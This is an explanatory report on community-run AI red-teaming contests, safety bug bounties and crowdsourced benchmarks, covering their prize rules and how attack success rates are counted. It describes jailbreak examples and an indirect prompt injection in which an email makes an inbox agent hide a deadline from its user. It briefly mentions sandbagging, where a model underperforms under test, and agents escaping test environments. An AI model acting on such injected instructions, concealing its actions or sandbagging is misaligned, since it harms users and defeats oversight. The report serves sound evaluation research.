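# Incentives and manipulation in community-contributed AI safety evaluations

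## How outsiders test AI systems and what their results are used for

A community-contributed evaluation is a test of an AI system in which people outside the organisation running the test supply the attacks, flaw reports, questions or votes. AI developers, governments and academic researchers run these tests and cite the results as evidence of how safe or capable a model is. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which answer written requests, or agents, which use such a model to read web pages, send email or edit files for a user.

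Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often place filters around them. Much outside testing consists of attempts to get past these guardrails. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that elicits output the guardrails should have blocked. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), retells an old example in which a user asked the model to help them fall asleep by giving bomb-making instructions, as their grandmother used to do.

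In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't talk to the model directly but hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them against its user's interest. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline.

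### Three forms and their history

A red-teaming competition is a time-limited contest in which contributors try to make a model break stated rules. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long one on agents with a prize pool of $171,800, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contributors made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in the competition.

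A safety bug bounty is an offer to pay for reports of unsafe model behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden requests, in this case ten questions about biology and chemistry.

The third form is the crowdsourced benchmark, a test whose questions, or whose judgements of answers, come from many outside contributors. Some organisers collect exam questions from experts, while others let users vote on which of two answers is better. Attacks can also serve as questions. After a three-week contest with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each pairing of model and scenario. A benchmark's answer key is the set of answers it treats as correct.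 A held-out set is test material that the organiser keeps from contributors and developers until scoring. Contamination means that test material, or a close copy of it, is in the data a developer used to train or tune the model, so a good score may reflect memory.

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes, and OpenAI (2023) began doing so in April of that year, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. The program did not pay for jailbreaks. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the reason given in the program's rules, which is that safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A patch can usually fix a security hole, but reducing a model's tendency to give dangerous advice may take months of research. OpenAI asked people to report such problems through a separate form, without pay.

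In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas hosted a public exercise in red-teaming large language models. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran it, and the White House science office helped design it, according to Mislove's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023). Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were tested, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over two and a half days 2,244 people produced more than 17,000 conversations, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The 2024 exercise at DEF CON went further and asked for statistical evidence of flaws. That autumn the US standards institute NIST worked with Humane Intelligence on an exercise that was open to any adult US resident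 and enrolled 457 people. A Singapore government agency held another across nine countries and languages.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty on 25 March 2026. Among other things, it pays for attacks that hijack a user's agent and work at least half the time. It still excludes jailbreaks, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. The 2023 objection still partly applies, because outside the listed categories OpenAI considers paying for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix.

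The sums have since grown. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Two weeks later, OpenAI raised its maximum payout for a single security finding to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

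### Who takes part, and what each wants

Every such test has contributors who make submissions, an organiser that runs it, a sponsor that pays for it, and a developer that made the model. One body can hold several of these roles. In its own bounties, OpenAI is the organiser, sponsor and developer. Gray Swan organised the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several developers sponsored it. Developers also helped design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

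That contest shows the whole path from a prize rule to a published number:

- **Rules and rewards.** The organiser set 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.
- **Submissions.** Contributors made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, whose names the organiser disguised to stop people from favouring particular targets. They handed in 67,634 of these for judging.
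- **Judging.** A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. A second judge, working from a written template, scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion and passed it only above 7. The judges accepted 8,648 submissions as breaks, that is, as having made the model violate a rule.
- **Published number.** The attack success rate is breaks divided by attempts. It ran from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least.
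- **Reuse.** Developers in the partnership received the attacks on their own models and on openly available ones. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything.

An early mistake affects later results. If a lenient judge accepts a weak attack, the success rate rises, and the attack may then enter the benchmark as a valid test item. The success rate is also sensitive to the choice of denominator. Across all models, it is about 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

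The usual complaints about in-house testing teams are also reasons to invite outsiders. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) lists three: in-house teams know too much about the system to test it blind, they look for harms the developer has already named, and their members are too alike. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) adds that an internal team will probably never recommend that its employer hold back a model, and that an external team that might do so usually lacks the power to enforce the recommendation. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises the paper examined, but no developer decided against release.

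Contributors take part for money, reputation and work. Gray Swan offers training certificates and can invite its best performers to join real testing engagements. A contributor who wants a prize has an incentive to look for the easiest break that counts, while the organiser wants broad coverage. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under time pressure kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder areas might get no testing.

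Outside testers and developers also disagree about publication. OpenAI's 2023 bounty forbade contributors to disclose what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that the best researchers refuse such terms when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about problems a company chooses not to fix. Developers have a reasonable argument for secrecy, since attackers can reuse a published attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking developers' claims about their models.

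Governments mainly want to learn how to measure security. CAISI writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the contest data to advise on future contests and improve its own security tests. Developers want attacks they can train against, and presumably a good result in the ranking. The organiser, Gray Swan, needs the goodwill of both. It stress-tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release and advertises itself as trusted by every major frontier lab, so some of its customers are in the ranking it publishes. This is a good reason to look for safeguards such as the disguised model names, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

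### What a result can establish

People call nearly all of this work red teaming, a term they use loosely. It comes from Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy. Cybersecurity later adopted it for teams that try to break into a particular system as a real intruder would. After the 2023 DEF CON exercise, CSET pointed out that contestants had mostly typed prompts, which some experts liken to stress-testing software. Such testing leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. Feffer and colleagues, who also surveyed 104 research papers, found no agreed definition of red teaming and no standard for reporting it. They concluded that offering it as a cure for every possible risk "verge[s] on security theater". CSET (2025) reports that participants in its December 2024 workshop still knew of no settled best practices. The statement that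 a developer has red-teamed a model therefore doesn't by itself establish who did the testing, for how long or with what access.

It also leaves open the kind of result. An existence finding shows that a flaw exists, and one reproducible break is enough to establish it. Measuring how often the flaw appears, or how one model compares with another, takes more than a collection of breaks. The winner of the top prize for a single submission at DEF CON in 2024 had to learn this difference during the event. A single jailbreak earned a first bounty, but the top prize went to a set of twenty prompts about nonexistent laws, submitted with statistics.

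In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers traditionally used red teaming to discover kinds of weakness but now increasingly use it to calculate attack success rates. They argue that these rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are sensible to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. For example, a new drug isn't shown to be better if more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Similarly, two attack success rates can differ because the attackers had different numbers of tries or the judges applied different standards.

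A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a lack of identified risks does not imply low risk, because bugs often escape testers, especially testers with little time or access. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result is worth. Let the unsafe model give a harmful answer at rate *p*ᵤ and the acceptable one at a lower rate *p*ₛ. After *n* independent prompts without a single harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

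Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

and the nearer this lies to 1, the less anyone has learned. Take 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and suppose the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The first would come through clean about 0.5% of the time and the second about 7%, so a clean sheet is nearly fourteen times as likely from the better model. That is good evidence. Now make the failures ten times rarer. The unsafe model comes through clean 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77%, the ratio is 0.77, and the clean sheet hardly separates them. To shift the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts when the harm occurs once in 100, and by the same formula some 460,000 when it occurs once in 100,000. A clean result can thus say a good deal about common harms and almost nothing about rare ones, which include some of the gravest.

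Human attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Kaur extends the argument to them by replacing the two harm rates with the chance that a given search succeeds against an unsafe model and the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed search provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. If both are 90%, a failed search provides no evidence. An organiser whose contributors find nothing therefore needs to know whether the same people would have succeeded against a less safe model. CSET suggests that tests of guardrails include a version of the model without them for comparison, which would help answer that question.

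All this assumes that nobody has adapted to the test. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because they find ways to change the number without changing what it was meant to track. A contributor can do this by collecting easy breaks, and a developer by training on the known attacks until the model resists those and little else. The benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contest is vulnerable to such training. The company keeps most of the attack texts from the public, but it has given its partner developers the successful attacks on their own models, so the set is only partly held out for them.

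## How prize rules and recruitment steer contributors

A contributor with a working attack can try it on the next model, look for a different weakness, spend a day writing a careful report, or keep it secret for now. The prize rules determine which of these pays best. Gray Swan's spring 2025 agent competition combined most of the common rules, so its rulebook is a good example of what they reward.

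### What each payment rule rewards

The simplest rule pays for every break. Gray Swan put $45,000 of its $171,800 into pools that it divided equally among valid breaks. If contributors made 3,000 breaks in the first two weeks, each break would earn $5. A break on a fragile model earned as much as one on a robust model, and contributors didn't have to change methods between breaks. The company counted only one break per contributor for each pairing of a model and a forbidden behaviour, which stopped people from submitting the same success repeatedly. They could still reuse a good template on other models and collect each time. Between 15 and 50% of attacks also work on other models, according to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so contributors had a reason to hurry.

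Equal pay per break should draw contributors to the weakest model. By Gray Swan's (2025) counts of chats and breaks, a break took about 15 chats on the weakest model, a version of Llama, and about 68 on the strongest, a version of Claude. Yet contributors opened more chats with the Claude model (110,000) than with the Llama one (76,000). This is probably due in large part to the rule that each contributor was paid for only one break per pairing of model and behaviour. Anyone who had broken Llama on every behaviour had to move to harder models to earn more. Many contributors evidently made little progress on those, since Llama still had three times as many breaks.

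Ranking prizes totalling $86,000 went to the contributors with the most breaks, and speed decided ties. The top five all finished on 924 breaks, so speed determined their order. A score of 924 means breaking 21 models on all 44 behaviours in the contest, so the five had presumably run out of targets. The fastest of them won $2,000 for the overall ranking and the slowest $1,000. Contributors aiming for the top gained nothing from using an unusual attack if a familiar one worked.

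Speed is a common criterion elsewhere too. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian (2024) told entrants to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, slightly favors careful contributors, because a tie goes to the one with the higher share of successful submissions and speed decides only if those shares are equal.

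A bounty for the first break draws contributors towards the models that are harder to break. Gray Swan paid $300 to the first person to break a given model on all the target behaviours of one stage of the contest. Familiar attack templates had presumably failed on the models still unclaimed. Because the runner-up got nothing, contributors had reason to rush and to keep partial results to themselves. The rules also forbade sharing attacks until 30 days after the contest. This ban keeps the competition fair, but it stops contributors from building on each other's work, and the organiser may pay many people for the same discovery.

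Contributors may also hold findings back from the organiser. The 2025 contest ran in four stages with new behaviours in each, and a technique discovered in a crowded stage might earn more in a later one, in the next contest, or in a bounty with a five-figure reward. It is hard to find out how often people do this, because unsubmitted attacks leave no record.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A contributor has ten hours left and a template that works on most models. In that time they can adapt it to make 20 more breaks, almost for certain. Or they can search for a new kind of flaw, with a one-in-four chance of finding it and then enough time for two breaks. The table gives their expected earnings under three rules:

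| Rule | Reuse the template | Search for a new flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for every break | 20 × $10 = $200 | ¼ × 2 × $10 = $5 |
| $600 for the first break of a model that has held out; the template has a 2% chance, a new flaw would succeed | 0.02 × $600 = $12 | ¼ × $600 = $150 |
| $40 for every break, multiplied by a novelty score from 0 to 1; the template scores 0.05, a new flaw 0.9 | 20 × $40 × 0.05 = $40 | ¼ × 2 × $40 × 0.9 = $18 |

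Under the first rule, reusing the template pays forty times as much as searching for a new attack. The first-break bounty makes the search pay more, until somebody else claims it. Paying for novelty narrows the gap to about two to one, but reuse still pays more because 20 slightly novel breaks are worth more than a small chance of two very novel ones. The organiser could change that by paying nothing for breaks with a novelty score below 0.1. Even then, the search fails three times in four, and a contributor who needs the money may prefer a smaller but certain sum.

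### Paying for novelty

Real contributors may not respond to novelty pay as the arithmetic suggests. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested this in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* with two experiments, in April and July 2025. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 521 US residents for the first experiment and 554 for the second through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each participant held three chats with a language model and tried to make it write harassing messages.

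After each reply, an OpenAI moderation program scored it for harassment from 0 to 1, and the experimenters' software scored it for novelty. To measure novelty, the software converted the reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and calculated the distance to the nearest earlier reply. After a run of replies about politics, a reply about sports would score high.

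Rehse and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of two groups. Members of the control group saw only the harassment score, and those in the treatment group saw both scores. If *b* is the maximum bonus in the control group, *h* the harassment score and *n* the novelty score, they earned:

- **Control group:** fixed payment + *b* × *h*
- **Treatment group:** fixed payment + *b* × *h* × *n*

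The novelty score *n* ranged from 0 to 1 in the first experiment and from 1 to 2 in the second. A reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.3 on the first scale would earn a control participant 0.8*b*. It would earn a treatment participant 0.24*b* in the first experiment and, if the second scale simply adds 1, 1.04*b* in the second. For the same reply, the treatment group could therefore earn no more than the control group in the first experiment and no less in the second. The two scales were meant to separate the effect of the novelty goal from the effect of lower pay, since treatment participants in the first experiment might have made less effort because they were paid less for the same reply.

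The main outcome was novelty-weighted harassment, *h* × *n*, for the best reply in each chat, averaged for each participant. Rehse and colleagues had predicted that novelty pay would raise it, but they found no sign of a rise in either experiment. One-sided tests in the opposite direction found a fall, with *p* = 0.025 in the first experiment and *p* = 0.037 in the second. Two-sided tests would roughly double these values, to 0.05 and 0.07, so neither experiment is strong evidence alone, though finding the same result twice is more persuasive.

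The loss came from the harassment score. People in the treatment group, who were paid for novelty, were significantly worse at getting harassing replies, and their best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could be due to chance. Their prompts were more varied than the control group's, by a small but statistically significant margin, and also differed in content on average. The model's replies were not consistently more diverse.

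In the first experiment, the treatment group produced more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus than the control group, which might still appeal to an organiser on a tight budget. Much of that advantage comes from the formula, which paid less for the same reply. In the second experiment, which used a more generous scale, the treatment group produced less per euro than the control group.

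Rehse and colleagues think that participants couldn't pursue two goals at once. Many struggled to get any harassment out of the model, and a large share of replies scored close to zero. The novelty requirement gave them a reason to abandon whatever had begun to work. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because the groups didn't differ significantly in the number of messages they sent. The novelty score was also a poor guide, because participants could learn from it that a reply resembled an earlier one, but not which topics nobody had tried. It fell over time for everyone, since later replies had more earlier ones to resemble, so in a live contest this kind of novelty pay would also reward participants for submitting quickly.

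They then looked only at replies above a minimum harassment score. At every threshold tested in both experiments, the treatment group's remaining replies were significantly more novel than the control group's. At some thresholds they also had higher novelty-weighted harassment. These results are used to support a minimum harm threshold, under which an organiser would pay the novelty bonus only for clearly harmful output, because a novel but harmless reply is of no use. The suggestion is sensible, but the experiments did not test it, since no participant worked under such a threshold. More of the treatment group's replies scored near zero, and those above the minimum may have come from its more skilful members.

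The paper is an unfinished draft, with placeholders where tables and citations should be. Its participant counts are inconsistent. The methods section lists 521 and 554 recruits, 1,075 in total, while the introduction and conclusion give "over 200 participants". Some recruits may have failed the initial comprehension check, but the draft doesn't report how many did, or how many people the tests cover. The target was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023. Experienced contributors might handle two goals better than people from an online panel did, but current models are much harder to break, which leaves less effort for novelty.

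Paying for distance between texts has a further problem, because a contributor can change the wording and keep the same underlying trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a parallel among automated attackers. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities ran two attack programs against the same small model. One program returned 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods new to both copies. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The 40 tasks are a small sample of known weak spots, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried.

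According to the researchers, the programs found a trick that worked and repeated it in new words. Both programs had checks meant to force variety, but the checks measured wording. The developers of one program reported that it had satisfied its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The score in the experiments by Rehse and colleagues depends on meaning, so changing capital letters would raise it less, but changing the subject would raise it a lot. An old trick could count as new if its theme changed from politics to sports.

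The Waterloo team therefore built a system that sorts attacks by technique and gives a program extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents hardened with the system. The system also trained agents to check each action against the user's request, so the reward for new techniques can explain only part of that result. A human contest could also reward new techniques, but somebody would have to decide which attacks share a technique, and contributors would dispute those decisions when money depended on them.

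In *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan already advertises an incentive for contributors to "find what's new, not re-run what's known". The 2025 rules only partly supported this. The first-break bounties may have required new methods, but the per-break pools and the rankings rewarded old ones in full. Gray Swan did require entries to be "meaningfully distinct" in one category, worth $10,000, in which contributors looked for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused.

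### A jury instead of a count

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models it had just released. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The contest ran for three weeks on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that entrants could submit at most five issues. A jury from several AI labs, including OpenAI, scored the issues on severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Entrants had to explain their strategy and how they found each flaw, and could earn credit for sharing their tools.

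With a limit of five submissions, a contributor gains nothing from a sixth variation on the same template and does better to pick the best findings and spend the remaining time on tests and explanation. But judges may give presentation too much weight, especially now that a language model can write an impressive report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

Judges can also steer contributors while a contest is running. According to the winner's account for CSET, the winning set at DEF CON in 2024 had only eight prompts when a judge wrote that it was close to a higher prize but needed 20. The contributor produced the other 12 largely by swapping different fictitious documents into the same template. Reusing a template was useful here because the aim was to show how often the model failed.

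The organisers made a less helpful change on the second day of that event, when they required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The same contributor had won their first bounty with an attack that switched between languages, so the new rule discouraged a kind of attack that had just worked.

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon (2025) welcomed the gpt-oss challenge's invitation to outsiders and called the contest meaningful progress, but criticized what its rules left out. Weedon pointed out that OpenAI asked for unreported flaws without making clear which flaws it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. The call gave little emphasis to familiar harms such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to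 explain which findings led to changes, since otherwise the exercise might be a form of "accountability theater". The question matters more than usual for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

The successful entries address part of this. According to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by ndurner, one of the presenters, the competition drew more than 600 submissions, and fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop. One team showed that the model could mistake text in a user's message for its own reasoning about policy. The team examined the model's internal activity to find out why, supplied code so that others could repeat the analysis, and found the same problem in another OpenAI model, o4-mini. This is hardly an exotic scenario, since a model that confuses a user's text with its own rules could be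 led into many of the familiar harms on Weedon's list.

The presenter's own entry earned an honourable mention. *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by ndurner, reports that the jury singled out for praise the part on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse when it seems to be under test. Sandbagging was on OpenAI's list of topics, so the jury got careful work on the subjects the sponsor had asked about. This supports Weedon's point that whoever writes the rules decides which risks receive attention. Neither blog post covers what OpenAI fixed as a result.

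### Who takes part

How well a prize rule works depends on who enters. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has become smaller. When the company opened Arena, its public contest platform, in September 2024, the targets were chatbots. Contributors broke some open models from Chinese labs within minutes, and clever contributors could usually break the models from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Now the targets are agents, and an attacker may have to configure a test environment and hide instructions in a web page or an image.

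Fredrikson sells access to these people, so he has an interest in describing them as scarce. Membership figures don't show whether they are. He puts the community at about 15,000, based on participation in its online chat channel, and says it would be shrinking without a lot of work by the company. Gray Swan advertises a community of more than 23,000. Far fewer people compete in a typical contest. Gray Swan's *Systems online* reports 631 participants in the first one, and the contest on indirect prompt injection had 464.

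Evidence from other contests supports him to some extent. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed a ten-day contest with eleven challenges, held by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all eleven. Among the 217, about 98% solved the introductory task but only 34% solved the final one, which had several layers of defence. The 98% overstates how many participants could solve the introductory task, because Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they had solved something. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that many people know the simple tricks and far fewer can get past layered defences.

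Casual attackers now do badly against some systems. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. They averaged three attempts each, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient expert could do.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 partly to train more people. It introduced beginner challenges that stay open between contests, alongside a new $300,000 contest on indirect prompt injection that adds scenarios every week until 2 November. Gray Swan says the redesign makes red teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become competent without years of experience. For the same purpose, the 2025 contest paid $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to score a break. Other companies recruit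 just as widely. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces a $100,000 contest with the line "Anyone who can type can play", though the hardest levels are reserved for experts.

Gray Swan runs its most sensitive tests in private arenas for leading developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. The public Arena offers only guarded models, with good reason, since an unguarded model might give real help to someone with bad intentions. But if comparisons with unguarded models take place only in private, outsiders have to interpret the public results without them.

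Vetting also changes the incentives. A contributor in an open contest can earn a reputation by explaining an attack once the ban on sharing ends. In a private contest, both reputation and future invitations depend on the organiser's opinion. This should encourage reliable work but might also make contributors reluctant to criticise the organiser or its customers.

### Contributors who use AI agents

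Contributors could also use AI agents to attack the models. Gray Swan's early Arena rules banned automated tools, scripts and bots and required people to write their submissions by hand, and the 2025 contest kept the ban. The stated reason was fairness, but there is also an economic reason. In the invented example above, ten hours of reuse produced 20 breaks. A program might produce thousands, and a pool that pays equally for each break would go to whoever had the most computing power. Judging by the Waterloo experiments, many of those breaks would be the same few tricks in different words.

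Criminals and spies will not write their attacks by hand, so an organiser who bans automation learns only what people can do alone, which may be a shrinking part of the real threat. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle*, a contest about breaking into computer networks with $100,000 in cash prizes, therefore lets contributors use AI agents for coding and analysis at any point. One of its aims is to see where the agents excel and where human intuition is still better.

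According to Kahn, the 2026 Arena requires a human participant to drive each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The rule appears to be mainly a safety measure, since an unattended agent could attack somebody else's computer. The company also runs its tests in simulated environments and watches for signs that an agent has found a way out.

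### Motives, unpaid work and access

Money is only part of what draws contributors. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer, told Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* that he began breaking models for fun. He had never fully supported AI and sometimes found it funny to see a model fail, but he later came to think the testing was important. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges on the Arena and made $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. The DEF CON winner said the motivation to continue after the judge's encouraging comment was "both monetary and interpersonal".

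Others hope for a career. The 2025 agent competition offered its top ten contributors fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) reports that by June of that year it had paid out more than $370,000 across its contests and hired more than ten participants as contractors. A contributor who wants a job has reason to do thorough work that no prize rule rewards, but also to chase rank if rank determines who gets an interview.

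Most contest work goes unpaid. Gray Swan awarded cash to 161 of the thousands of people who took part in its 2025 competition. Anyone who had earned less than $100 had to carry the sum over to a future contest. By contrast, the participants whom Rehse and colleagues hired through Prolific received a fixed payment for taking part, and averaged £6.41 an hour in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second. A contest contributor can work for weeks and receive nothing, while the organiser keeps the results. The early Arena terms gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use every entry for any purpose, whether or not it won a prize.

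People who enjoy the work may not mind the arrangement, but it probably affects who stays, because it favours those with spare time, a secure income or a good chance of winning. Someone who knows a lot about a particular harm, such as a nurse or a social worker, may have none of these.

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether the public in red-teaming exercises is something to protect or "a resource being used". They conducted 26 interviews and observed three public red-teaming events. They consider the events valuable as education, because people learn how the systems fail while using them. But the public can test only systems that developers have already built, and has little say in their design. Singh and colleagues want evaluations to start from people's everyday experience of harm, early enough in development for the findings to change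 the product. Higher prizes would not achieve this, because contributors would still be looking for the failures the organiser had chosen to pay for.

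## What attack success rates from competitions measure

Gray Swan published an attack success rate for almost every model in its two large agent contests. These rates depend on the model, on how the organiser defined an attempt, and on who the attackers were.

### The two contests

The first contest, the spring 2025 agent competition, ran from 8 March to 6 April. Each model played an agent with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and contributors tried to make it violate its own rules. In some scenarios they talked to the agent directly, and in others they had to use an indirect prompt injection. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people took part, and about 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

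*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reported the results of the second contest in March 2026. The contest's 464 participants attempted only indirect prompt injections. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In each attempt, a participant wrote a piece of text, and the agent read it and took a single turn.

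Across all models, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first contest and 3.2% in the second. The similarity means little, because the contests used different models and tasks, and most scenarios in the second required the agent to hide what it had done.

Dziemian and colleagues describe the second contest's rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. Contributors could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that some place around their models, and disabled extended reasoning on all but three models. But the rate is an average over everybody's attempts, including beginners' first tries, so a skilled attacker could succeed considerably more often.

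### What counts as an attempt

In the second contest, a contributor could try an attack in a chat, look at the agent's response, and decide whether to submit the chat for judging. Contributors submitted about a quarter of their chats, so the success rate is 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates for each model are percentages of chats.

The share of submissions that succeed depends heavily on how well contributors recognise a success. If the organiser penalised failed submissions, people would submit only when they felt sure, and the rate would rise without any change in the models. The share of chats that succeed is a better measure, but it also depends on how contributors work. A contributor who succeeds on the 50th slight variation of an attack has a success rate of 2%, while one who thinks for an hour and succeeds on the second try has a rate of 50%. A chat also counts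 as a failure if the attack worked but the contributor never submitted it.

The first contest has a larger discrepancy. When Gray Swan divided breaks by chats, no model's rate exceeded 6.49%, but a table in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall average of 12.7%. The table can't be a simple breakdown of the same numbers, because its lowest entry, for direct attempts at forbidden actions, is 4.2%, which is higher than the 3.4% total.

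The paper's definitions suggest two explanations, and either or both could be right. First, the paper divides breaks by "user sessions", and a session may contain several chats. If this accounts for the whole difference, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of between three and four chats in each. Second, the paper calls the table's entries averages, and an average over scenarios gives a scenario with few attempts as much weight as one with many. Suppose contributors make 900 attempts and 9 breaks in one scenario, and 100 attempts and 30 breaks in another. The overall rate is 3.9% (39 breaks in 1,000 attempts), but the average of the two scenarios' rates is 15.5%. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time in the table and direct ones 5.7%, so indirect-attack scenarios could have raised the average in this way.

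An organiser can also count scenarios instead of attempts and ask in how many of them anybody succeeded at all. By that measure, every model in the first contest failed completely, since contributors broke each of them on every forbidden behaviour. Zou could therefore describe the Arena's results both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. The measures compare as follows:

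| Contest | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Breaks ÷ chats | 3.4% |
| Spring 2025 | Breaks ÷ user sessions, averaged | 12.7% |
| Spring 2025 | Behaviours broken at least once | 100% for every model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Breaks ÷ chats | 3.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Breaks ÷ submissions | 12.8% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% to 100%, depending on the model |

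Contributors broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%), although only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar gap in a test by Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In several areas, including prompt injection, attempts on the Beam model rarely succeeded, but the attacker found at least one working attack in most scenarios. For a company worried about a patient attacker, the share of scenarios broken is the more relevant figure, though it can only grow as people make more attempts.

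Some benchmarks report an intermediate figure, the chance that an attacker succeeds within *k* attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, this would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

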